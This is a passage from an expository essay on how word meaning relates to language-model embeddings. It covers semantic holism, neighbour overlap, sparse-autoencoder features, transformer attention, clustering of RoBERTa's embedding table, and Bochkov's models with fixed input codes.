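Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it. This seems a good answer to the fear that one new word will upset the whole language. Fodor and Lepore are right that every change spreads, since even "know" moved a little, but the effects can be too small to matter. Grindrod and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared such changes with the pull of tiny, distant particles, which physicists ignore. They also see the remaining instability as useful. Researchers have traced the change in "awful" from roughly "awe-inspiring" to "terrible" by comparing its neighbours in texts from different periods.

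The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence than the result from the novel because word2vec starts from random numbers. Some neighbours might have changed even if the researchers had trained it twice on the same articles. They mention this problem, but a proper test would train each model several times and check whether adding the encyclopedia changes the neighbours more than retraining on the same text does.

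"Atomism" also shows that stability does not guarantee accuracy. Seven of its ten neighbours stayed the same when its uses increased more than seventyfold, but its nearest neighbour in both models was "hermeneutics", the theory of interpretation, which has little to do with atoms. The vectors may mainly reflect that philosophers use the word "atomism".

### Counting shared neighbours

The comparison in the table works for any two spaces whose vocabularies overlap. Let $N_k^A(w)$ be the set of the $k$ words closest to $w$ in space $A$, and $N_k^B(w)$ the same for space $B$. The overlap is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

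$$\text{overlap}_k(w)=\frac{|N_k^A(w)\cap N_k^B(w)|}{k}$$

Suppose we train one model on newspapers and another on manuals for vets, and list five neighbours for each word. The lists here are invented.

| Word | Neighbours in the newspapers | Neighbours in the manuals | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | puppy, cat, pet, horse, hound | cat, puppy, canine, hound, horse | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| vaccine | jab, virus, vaccination, drug, dose | vaccination, dose, booster, drug, injection | 3/5 = 0.6 |
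| tick | tock, clock, box, cross, click | flea, mite, louse, parasite, mosquito | 0/5 = 0 |

The newspaper vectors can have 300 numbers and the others 50, because we are comparing lists of words. The Nebraska problem also becomes manageable, because if "Guadalajara" is missing from one vocabulary, we can leave it out and compare only the neighbours that are in both.

Chance is too low a standard for judging whether a word has the same meaning in both spaces. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two random lists of five would share a word only about once in 400 tries. A single shared neighbour is therefore far more than we would expect by chance, but it hardly shows that the meaning is the same. The result also depends on how many neighbours we compare. For "atomism", seven of the ten nearest words stayed the same when the encyclopedia was added, but only two of the nearest five did.

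A more serious problem is that the method matches neighbours by their spelling. Suppose again that all English speakers start using "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs. Before the change, the five nearest words to "dog" might be "cat", "puppy", "hound", "pet" and "horse". Afterwards, they might be "cat", "kitten", "rabbit", "pet" and "horse". Three of the five are the same, as with "vaccine", although "dog" now refers to different animals. Overlapping neighbours show that a word has stayed in the same region, but words in the same region can refer to different things.

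### How much overlap is enough?

Grindrod and colleagues consider the objection that they have given no threshold for successful communication, and suggest that there may not be one. In their example, a friend who is cooking asks whether you like peas. You say yes, and dinner arrives with marrowfat peas, which you don't like. Your meanings of "peas" already differed slightly, but the difference didn't matter until the meal. On this view, successful communication is a matter of degree, and we speak of failure when we notice the consequences. They add that if there is a threshold, we will have to find it by observing when people complain of being misunderstood, because we can't find it in the vectors alone.

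The example helps the holists' case, but it also suggests that their measure leaves out what a word applies to. Things went wrong because the cook counted marrowfat peas as "peas" and you didn't. That difference could be large or small in a vector space, depending on how often people write about marrowfat peas.

Durstewitz and Buehler measured how much people's meanings differ by turning their definitions of nine concepts into vectors. The average cosine between two people's definitions was about 0.69 for "jacket" and about 0.57 for "plant", while definitions of "rose" and definitions of "flower" averaged 0.60. So two people's definitions of "plant" were, on average, less alike than one person's definition of "rose" and another's of "flower". No single cutoff would therefore count every pair of "plant" definitions as the same in meaning and every rose–flower pair as different.

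Some of this variation must come from what people chose to mention rather than what they meant. They had at most 150 characters, and someone who writes about leaves may know as much about roots as someone who mentions them. When Durstewitz and Buehler predicted a person's choice of examples from somebody else's definition instead of her own, their accuracy fell from 63 to 61 per cent. This difference was small but statistically reliable, so most of what the definitions captured was shared between people.

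Their study also supports comparing spaces by the distances within them. When they repeated it with two other embedding models, two people's definitions that were far apart in one space tended to be far apart in the others, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.84 for each concept.

Brain researchers also struggle to decide when two systems are alike. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls their field "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for measuring similarity. Measuring the overlap of neighbours is another method, and it could give a different result from comparing all the distances. This makes it hard to treat sameness of meaning as a single fact that each method measures more or less well. It may be better to ask whether two spaces are alike enough for a particular purpose, such as searching documents or following an order.

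### Meanings as bundles of features

A simpler standard would be available if each meaning consisted of parts. "King" might be a combination of the features *male*, *royal* and *leader*, and two spaces would then give it the same meaning if they gave it the same features. Fodor defended a view of this kind with Jerrold Katz in the 1960s but later turned against it. The view has become attractive again because researchers have found millions of apparently meaningful features in language models.

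The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that takes apart the internal vectors of the first:

1. Researchers run text through a language model and record its internal vector $x$ for each word or word part, at a chosen layer.
2. They feed $x$ to the autoencoder, which has a single hidden layer with many more units than $x$ has numbers. Each unit $i$ computes a strength $f_i$, which is zero or more.
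3. Each unit also has a direction $d_i$ in the model's space. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its unit's strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction $\hat{x}=\sum_i f_i d_i$.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce the following quantity, in which $\lambda$ is a number the researchers choose:

$$|x-\hat{x}|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

5. Researchers look at the texts that activate each unit most strongly and give the unit a label. Often another language model writes the label.

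The part of the formula before the plus sign penalises bad reconstructions. The part after it penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from a few units and leave the rest at zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. Without the second penalty, it could copy its input. The hidden layer has to be large because language models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are not at right angles to one another.

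In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether these features are the parts that make up meanings. Adding the features together rebuilds the vector, but he argues by analogy that this does not show they are. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips. Many strips will be identical, and we can reassemble all the words from a stock of strips, but the strips are not parts of the words' meanings. The features are better candidates than the strips because people can often say what the features respond to, so he looks at what those things are.

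He takes the word "growing" from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator describes himself as growing grim about the mouth. In a small language model that researchers had analysed with 4,096 features, only four were noticeably active:

| What the feature responds to | Strength, as a percentage of its maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" and its other forms | 45 |
| words that tend to come before "me", "myself" or "I" | 15 |
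| words ending in "-ing" | 12 |
| physical verbs, especially about the body | 8 |

Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clean, and so favourable to the view he is criticising. Even here, most of the meaning comes from a feature for the word "grow" itself. Analysing "growing" as "grow" plus "-ing" is correct, but it doesn't explain what growing is. A traditional decomposition would also have broken "grow" down into something like *become* and *larger*.

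Using more features doesn't help. Later researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features, far more than there are words in English, so nothing forces the autoencoders to find a small stock of basic meanings. The penalty on activity also favours odd results. Suppose an autoencoder has features for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*. A blue square activates two of them. With six features instead, one for each combination of colour and shape, a blue square would activate only one, so a larger autoencoder may learn *blue square* as a unit. Similarly, an autoencoder with a feature for the name "Lily" may learn another for women's names other than "Lily", so that "Lily" doesn't activate both. Newer designs encourage some features to be more general, but in a sample of the most general ones, Grindrod found a feature for terms related to databases.

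*Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* uses another method and gives somewhat better evidence for the feature view. Musil and Mareček (2024) collected vectors for 250,000 words from Llama 3 and split them into 512 components using independent component analysis, a technique invented for separating the sounds in a recording. They treated each component as either present or absent in a word. Some combinations fit the feature view well. "Quintet", for example, has a component for musical instruments and one for numbers. But more than ten components grouped words by the letters they begin or end with. The technique also returns however many components the researcher requests. When Musil and Mareček requested 1,024, the component they matched with the one for instruments was about musicians. So their results show that words have features in common, but not that all meanings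 come from a fixed list of features.

### "Red" without colour

One of Fodor's reasons for abandoning the view applies even to a perfect list of features. If we remove *unmarried* from the meaning of "bachelor", we are left with *man*, which is itself a meaning. But suppose that "red" means *colour* plus whatever distinguishes red from the other colours, and we remove *colour*. If what remains picks out only red, it already picks out a colour, so *colour* added nothing. If it doesn't, it is hard to say what it could mean.

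This problem is easy to overlook with vectors, because subtracting one from another always gives a new vector. We can subtract a direction for colour from the vector for "red", but the result may not represent a possible meaning. Grindrod adds that features come in degrees, and asks what it would mean for "king" to contain half as much of *royal*, but he leaves the problem unsolved. A defender might say that features describe how meanings resemble each other and were never supposed to be detachable parts. This would avoid Fodor's objection by giving up the claim that meanings consist of features.

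### Does holism survive?

Grindrod concludes that holism survives. He argues that features are meaningful units on a par with words, and that features with related content lie near each other just as words do, so we can add them to the network of words as extra points. The one difficulty he sees is that a network needs separate points, but there might be infinitely many features, because there is always another direction between any two. He replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning.

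This seems right about salt but less so about colours, because there is another shade between any two. Grindrod allows that some meanings may be continuous. The difficulty may not be very serious, because relations can hold among infinitely many things. For example, every number is greater or less than every other, whether or not we can draw them all as points in a network. A holist could therefore give up the network picture and still claim that meaning depends on relations.

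A bigger problem for holists is that closeness in the space fits the feature view equally well. Suppose "king" has the features *person*, *royal* and *male*, and "queen" has *person*, *royal* and *female*, each with a strength of 1 and at right angles to the others. Their cosine is then 2/3, because they share two of their three features. Fodor and Lepore pointed out against Churchland that a theory of meanings as bundles of features also yields measures of similarity. So we cannot tell from the distances between words whether the relations make up the meanings or merely result from them. Grindrod makes a good case that sparse autoencoders have not found the basic parts that the feature view needs, but this removes evidence for the feature view without adding any for holism. It could suit atomism equally well, and Grindrod himself remarks that a flat list of separately labelled features looks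 more like atomism than like a theory of parts.

Holism works better as an account of how to compare two spaces. Even if meanings were bundles of features, a researcher could not tell whether a feature in one model was the same as a feature in another just by comparing their numbers. She would have to check whether the two features respond to the same words, or whether they have similar relations to the other features in their own models.

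## How do language models use stored word vectors?

A language model contains a table of word vectors and the layers that process them, so we can study what the table contains separately from what the model does with it.

### The path of "bank"

Suppose a chatbot has to continue the text "She swam to the bank". Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, explains without much mathematics how a transformer changes a word's vector to suit its context. Slightly simplified, the process goes like this:

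1. The program splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and copies each token's row from the table. The row for "bank" is the same in texts about rivers and texts about loans.
2. It multiplies each row by three sets of trained weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
3. It takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of each word in the text so far, including "bank" itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.
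4. It multiplies each word's value by that word's weight, adds up the results, and adds the total to the vector for "bank".
5. A small neural network, the feed-forward layer, then makes a further change to each word's vector separately.
6. The next layer repeats steps 2 to 5 with different weights, and so on through all the layers.
7. The program compares the final vector for the last word with an output column for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Word2vec makes its predictions in the same way.

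Steps 2 to 4 are called attention. In symbols, with $q$ for queries, $k$ for keys and $v$ for values:

$$x'_{\text{bank}}=x_{\text{bank}}+\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q_{\text{bank}}\cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_{\text{bank}}\cdot k_m)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the first number in each vector stands for money and the second for rivers, though single numbers in real models rarely have such a clear meaning. The static vector for "bank" is (1, 1), halfway between money and rivers.

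| Word | Score with "bank" | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| swam | 2 | 0.56 | (0, 2) |
| to | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| the | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| bank | 1 | 0.21 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The weighted values add up to about (0.10, 1.23), so the new vector for "bank" is (1.10, 2.23). Its cosine with the river direction rises from 0.71 to 0.90, and its cosine with the money direction falls to 0.44. If the text had been "She lent to the bank", with the value (2, 0) and the same score for "lent", the vector would have moved just as far towards money.

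Each layer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, each with different weights. A standard version of BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. Designers don't assign tasks to the heads, but training may lead one head to separate the senses of words and another to connect pronouns with nouns.

The models behind chatbots adjust each word's vector using only the words before it. In "The bank was slippery", the vector for "bank" cannot use "slippery", so the model has to identify the kind of bank at a later word. BERT uses context from both sides of a word.

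### Do words need fixed meanings?

If context can change a vector this much, the rows of the table might be only labels that identify each word for the later layers. Some philosophers and psychologists have proposed something similar about people.

What we say with a word varies with the occasion. Suppose somebody has painted a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" may be true when a photographer is looking for something green, and false when a botanist is identifying the plant. Recanati (2010), in *Contextualism*, describes this as modulation, in which context adjusts a word's fixed meaning. Meaning eliminativism goes further and denies that there is a fixed meaning to adjust. Thuns (2018) defines it as the view that people work out a word's meaning in context without using any meaning that stays the same across contexts.

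Eliminativists still have to explain why "dog" and "cat" affect a listener differently. In one version of eliminativism, based on the psychologist Douglas Hintzman's work, the listener remembers earlier uses of the word and works out from them what it means now. Jeffrey Elman treated words as stimuli that act directly on a person's mental state, much as a smell or a flash of light does. Elman (2009) argued that a mental dictionary would have to contain either many things that do not seem to belong in one or almost nothing, and proposed to explain our knowledge of words without one. Rayo (2011), in *A Plea for Semantic Localism*, also defends a conception of language that does not rely on linguistic meanings. As Grindrod explains, Rayo associates each word with a "grab-bag" of memories, images and facts, from which we take what we need on each occasion.

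Eliminativists deny that speakers need a dedicated, context-free store of information about what each word means. Quine denied that meanings are objects, so someone could agree with him and still think that we have a mental dictionary.

Thuns thinks that unqualified eliminativism has little appeal, but for a language model it is a serious possibility that we can test. A row in the table has only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, while the rest of the model has many millions or billions. Training might therefore leave the rows as labels and put all the information about meaning in the later layers.

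Grindrod objects that the vectors that go into attention and the ones that come out are objects of the same kind, so anyone who accepts the contextual vectors as meanings cannot reject the static ones for having the wrong format. This is true, but a label can have the right format too. A row of 768 random numbers has the same format as a contextual vector of 768 numbers but contains no information about meaning, so we have to look at what the static vectors contain.

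Grindrod also examines BERT's table of stored word vectors. The nearest neighbours of "horse" include "cattle", "cow" and "bike", so its row contains some information about the word's meaning. The neighbours of "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk", so a single row covers both the geological and musical meanings. He treats a row as a core meaning that context always modifies. This seems fair for "horse" but odd for "rock", because its two meanings have no common core.

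### Sorting a model's table into 200 groups

A few lists of neighbours could be lucky choices, but Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) examined a whole table in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*. The table came from RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model closely related to BERT, and has 768 numbers for each of 50,265 tokens. A program placed 200 points in the space, then assigned every token to the nearest point and moved each point to the average position of its tokens. It repeated the assigning and moving until the groups settled. The largest group had 1,524 tokens and the smallest had one.

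They then read through the groups. They set aside 74 that consisted only of symbols and word fragments or were devoted to a few specific words. Many of the others reflected spelling or grammar, such as words ending in "-ing" or words with a capital letter. They listed 67 groups as clear examples of words related by meaning. These included groups for smells ("smell", "scent", "aroma"), parts of the body, and what they labelled "Halloween figures" ("vampire", "monsters", "dragons").

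People are good at finding a theme in almost any list, and some of the labels are a stretch. "Many", for instance, is their label for a group whose most central words include "both", "between" and "combination". Their second study is more convincing because it does not depend on labels. It uses ratings that psychologists had collected from people for five properties of words:

- concreteness, which is high for "bicycle" and low for "justice"
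- age of acquisition, or how old people are when they learn the word
- valence, or how pleasant the word is
- iconicity, or how far the form of the word resembles its meaning, as in "fizzle"
- taboo, or how far it is a swear word

For valence, they had ratings for 8,751 tokens, which they sorted into eight bands. One group, with words such as "horrible", "bizarre" and "disgusting", contained 340 rated words. Of these, 79 per cent were in the three least pleasant bands, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words. To find out whether chance could explain this, they calculated how probable the group's exact counts $C_1,\dots,C_8$ would be if its $m$ words were a random draw from all the rated words, with $p_i$ as the overall share of words in band $i$:

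$$P=\frac{m!}{C_1!\,C_2!\cdots C_8!}\prod_{i=1}^{8}p_i^{C_i}$$

For this group, $P$ is about $10^{-154}$. Any exact set of counts is improbable, so they also drew 100,000 random sets of 340 words and calculated $P$ for each. The real group's value was far below all of the random sets' values. They counted a group as sensitive to a property only if fewer than about 5 in 100,000 random sets would have a value that low. With 200 groups and five properties, we would expect almost no groups to pass this test by chance.

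| Property | Groups sensitive to it, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | 36 |
| Valence | 27 |
| Iconicity | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

Altogether, 73 groups were sensitive to at least one property. Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the six taboo results because each of those groups contained only one word with a taboo rating. They discount one of the age-of-acquisition results for a similar reason, and they doubt the iconicity result, which may only reflect word length.

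They also warn that a group can be sensitive to a property without being about it. A group of medical terms, for example, is sensitive to taboo, probably because words like "cancer" make people uncomfortable. Some groups reflect facts about the world more than the meanings of words. "Trump", "Obama" and "Putin" are grouped together because they are names of politicians, but it is doubtful that being a politician is part of what a name means.

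Most groups were not sensitive to any given property, and for an average word, knowing its group gave little information about its valence. But these results are enough to reject the idea that the rows are mere labels, at least in RoBERTa. There is also some evidence from a newer model, Mistral Nemo (2024), whose table Bochkov (2025) plotted in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*. Words for numbers, professions and animals each tended to lie near others of their kind, although the plot as a whole had little visible structure.

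Grindrod and Grindrod found that the table of stored word vectors contains information about meaning, and they conclude that language models "do still require a lexical store of semantic information". Their study does not show that models require such a store, because they did not change the table to see whether the model uses that information, or train a model without it.

### Models with meaningless input vectors

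In 2025, Bochkov trained language models whose stored vectors weren't based on meaning. He made a small picture of each token's letters, compressed it into a vector, and kept that vector fixed while the rest of the model learned. Tokens of similar length had similar vectors, whatever they meant. The model learned to predict text about as well as one with an ordinary table of learned vectors. Even pictures of random dots worked, though training took 5 to 10 times as long.

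Bochkov also reported that the model with fixed pictures scored 22.29 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the model with a trained table scored 11.37 per cent. Guessing would get 25 per cent right, so neither model showed any knowledge of the answers, and the scores are no evidence that fixed vectors are better. Bochkov suggested that ordinary tables interfere with learning because they have to represent both the form of a word and its meaning.

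The pictures also carried some information about meaning, since "dog" and "dogs" look alike and have related meanings. His later experiments avoid this by using the number that every token in a vocabulary already has. A computer can write that number as a row of sixteen 0s and 1s. If "dog" is token 417, its code is 0000000110100001. Token 416 has the same code except for the last digit, even if it is an unrelated word such as "teapot". The program repeats the code until it is as long as an ordinary word vector, and training never changes the resulting vector.

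In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) trained three models with such codes and three with an ordinary trained table, each with about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models with codes had an average perplexity of 2.36, and those with a table averaged 2.44. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 2.4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens. Bochkov does not claim that codes are better, and repeated runs of the same kind of model differed by more than the gap between the two averages.

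In larger models, the trained table had a clear advantage. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, one with an ordinary table and four with different versions of the fixed codes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Guessing | Trained table | Fixed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the most sensible continuation | 25 | 57.8 | 51.4–53.3 |
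| PIQA: choose the better way to do a practical task | 50 | 72.7 | 70.5–71.5 |
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | near 0 | 47.7 | 42.3–44.5 |

He trained each model only once, but the model with the trained table beat all four others on all three tests. Its advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. One of the models with codes had an extra layer, which brought its parameter count to within 2 per cent of the trained-table model's, and it still scored only 52.9 on HellaSwag and 42.9 on LAMBADA.

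### Where did the meaning go?

These results are compatible with those of Grindrod and Grindrod. A trained table contains information about meaning, which helps the model, but a model can learn to do much the same things with a table that lacks this information.

The models with fixed codes store information about words in their layers. Training gives each of the sixteen digits its own effect in the first layer. The code for "bank" produces the sum of the effects of its 1s, which later layers can turn into something more useful. Bochkov says that his models still learn representations and lack only an input table in which each token has its own trainable row.

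Language models also have an output table, with a column for every token. The model compares its final vector with these columns to choose the next token, and Bochkov let training change them. In his large models, the output table has about 100 million trainable numbers, as many as the input table he removed. So Bochkov's models still have a trained vector for every token, but they use it to choose the next token, not to represent the input. An experiment that fixed both tables would be a stronger test of whether a model can do without stored word vectors.

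Eliminativists might still find Elman's models encouraging. The code for "bank" contains no information about banks, and its effect on the model depends on the rest of the network and the rest of the text, which is roughly how Elman thought words affect people. But a believer in fixed meanings can reply that the network always receives the same code for "bank", and that its first response to the code could serve as a dictionary entry that is computed each time instead of looked up. Once information is spread over shared weights, it is hard to say whether a model has a dictionary, and looking for a stored table won't settle the question.

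His experiments also don't show how much an ordinary model relies on the information in its own table. A model trained with meaningless codes has to learn another way to distinguish "bank" from "teapot". An ordinary model may never learn one, so it may perform poorly if the vectors in its table are rearranged.

### Do contextual vectors describe words?

The vectors in a model's later layers, which take context into account, may be a better place to look for the meaning of "bank". But each of these vectors belongs to a single occurrence of "bank", and it is not obvious that a collection of them describes the word.

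Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, tested this on an early model. They ran BERT on a collection of old books and collected the final vector for every occurrence of every token. If these vectors describe words, the occurrences of "bank" should lie near each other and away from the occurrences of other words. For each occurrence, let $a$ be its distance from the average vector of its own word, and $b$ its distance from the nearest average of any other word. Its score is

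$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An occurrence 4 units from its own word's average and 5 from the nearest other word's average has a score of 0.2. If the other average were 3 units away, the score would be −0.25. The mean score was 0.06, and 25.9 per cent of occurrences had a negative score, meaning they were closer to another word's average than to their own.

Some of this is desirable. If the vector for "bank" in a sentence about swimming is closer to the average vector for "shore" than to the average for "bank", the model has probably understood the sentence better than a fixed vector would allow. Mickus and colleagues found that words with more dictionary definitions tended to have lower scores, which fits this explanation. But many occurrences of words with a single meaning also had negative scores.

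Averaging a word's contextual vectors across its occurrences gives a good description of the word. The cosines between BERT's averaged vectors had a correlation of 0.705 with people's ratings of word pairs in the MEN list, compared with 0.669 for word2vec vectors trained on books. The contextual vectors therefore contain information about the word itself, mixed with other information.

BERT's vectors also carried a trace of which sentence a word came from, which made them less useful for comparing sentences that BERT had processed together. Mickus and colleagues added up the vectors in each of two sentences to judge how related the sentences were. The correlation with human judgments was 0.59 when BERT processed the sentences separately and 0.37 when it processed them together, compared with 0.53 for Word2vec. The problem came largely from a training task about pairs of sentences, which RoBERTa's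 developers dropped.

Later work found more order in the contextual vectors. Grindrod cites a 2020 experiment by Nair and colleagues, who averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word. The distances between these averages tended to match people's judgments of how related the senses were. Unrelated senses, such as the two senses of "bank", were farther apart than closely related ones.

Even without BERT's fault, contextual vectors contain much more than the meaning of a word. The words "Birds fly" get different vectors if they follow "London is the capital of France", although their meaning is the same. Vectors differ even more from word meanings in models that predict the next word. Grindrod describes an experiment with the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Researchers found internal features for capitals, for states and then for Texas, and these made the model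 more likely to answer "Austin". The model makes this prediction from its vector for the last word of the prompt, "is". By the final layer, that vector has to point towards Austin, which is unrelated to the meaning of "is".

A contextual vector is therefore better described as a temporary record of the information the model is using at one point in a text. It usually includes something about the word at that point, particularly in the early layers, along with whatever else the model uses for its prediction. The static row is closer to a dictionary entry, because it is the same for every use of the word.

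### Does the model understand "bank"?

By late 2026 the strongest models could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also have no difficulty with the word "bank". If you tell one that you plan to camp on the bank tonight and that heavy rain is coming, it will warn you about the river.

If understanding a word is an ability, this is strong evidence that the model understands "bank", at least in conversation. If understanding also requires being able to pick out river banks, a model that processes only text fails, while one that also processes images may pass. Searle would say neither model understands anything, and Moore would first want to know whether the model's internal states resemble a person's. People can reach these different verdicts while agreeing about what the model does.

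Grindrod and Grindrod avoid the dispute over whether language models understand words by stipulating that they do in some sense, and then ask what this understanding consists of. This is a reasonable way to begin a study of the table of stored word vectors, but it means that their results cannot also be evidence that the models understand.

The contents of the table have surprisingly little effect on any of the verdicts. Suppose that engineers used Bochkov's codes to build a model that could give the same advice about camping as the best models today. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and his own models are far weaker. But if engineers did build one, someone who judges by ability would have to say that it understood "bank", although its stored input for the word was only a row of 0s and 1s. Searle would still say that it did not. Moore would look for the resemblance in the later layers,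 as he would have to in an ordinary model.
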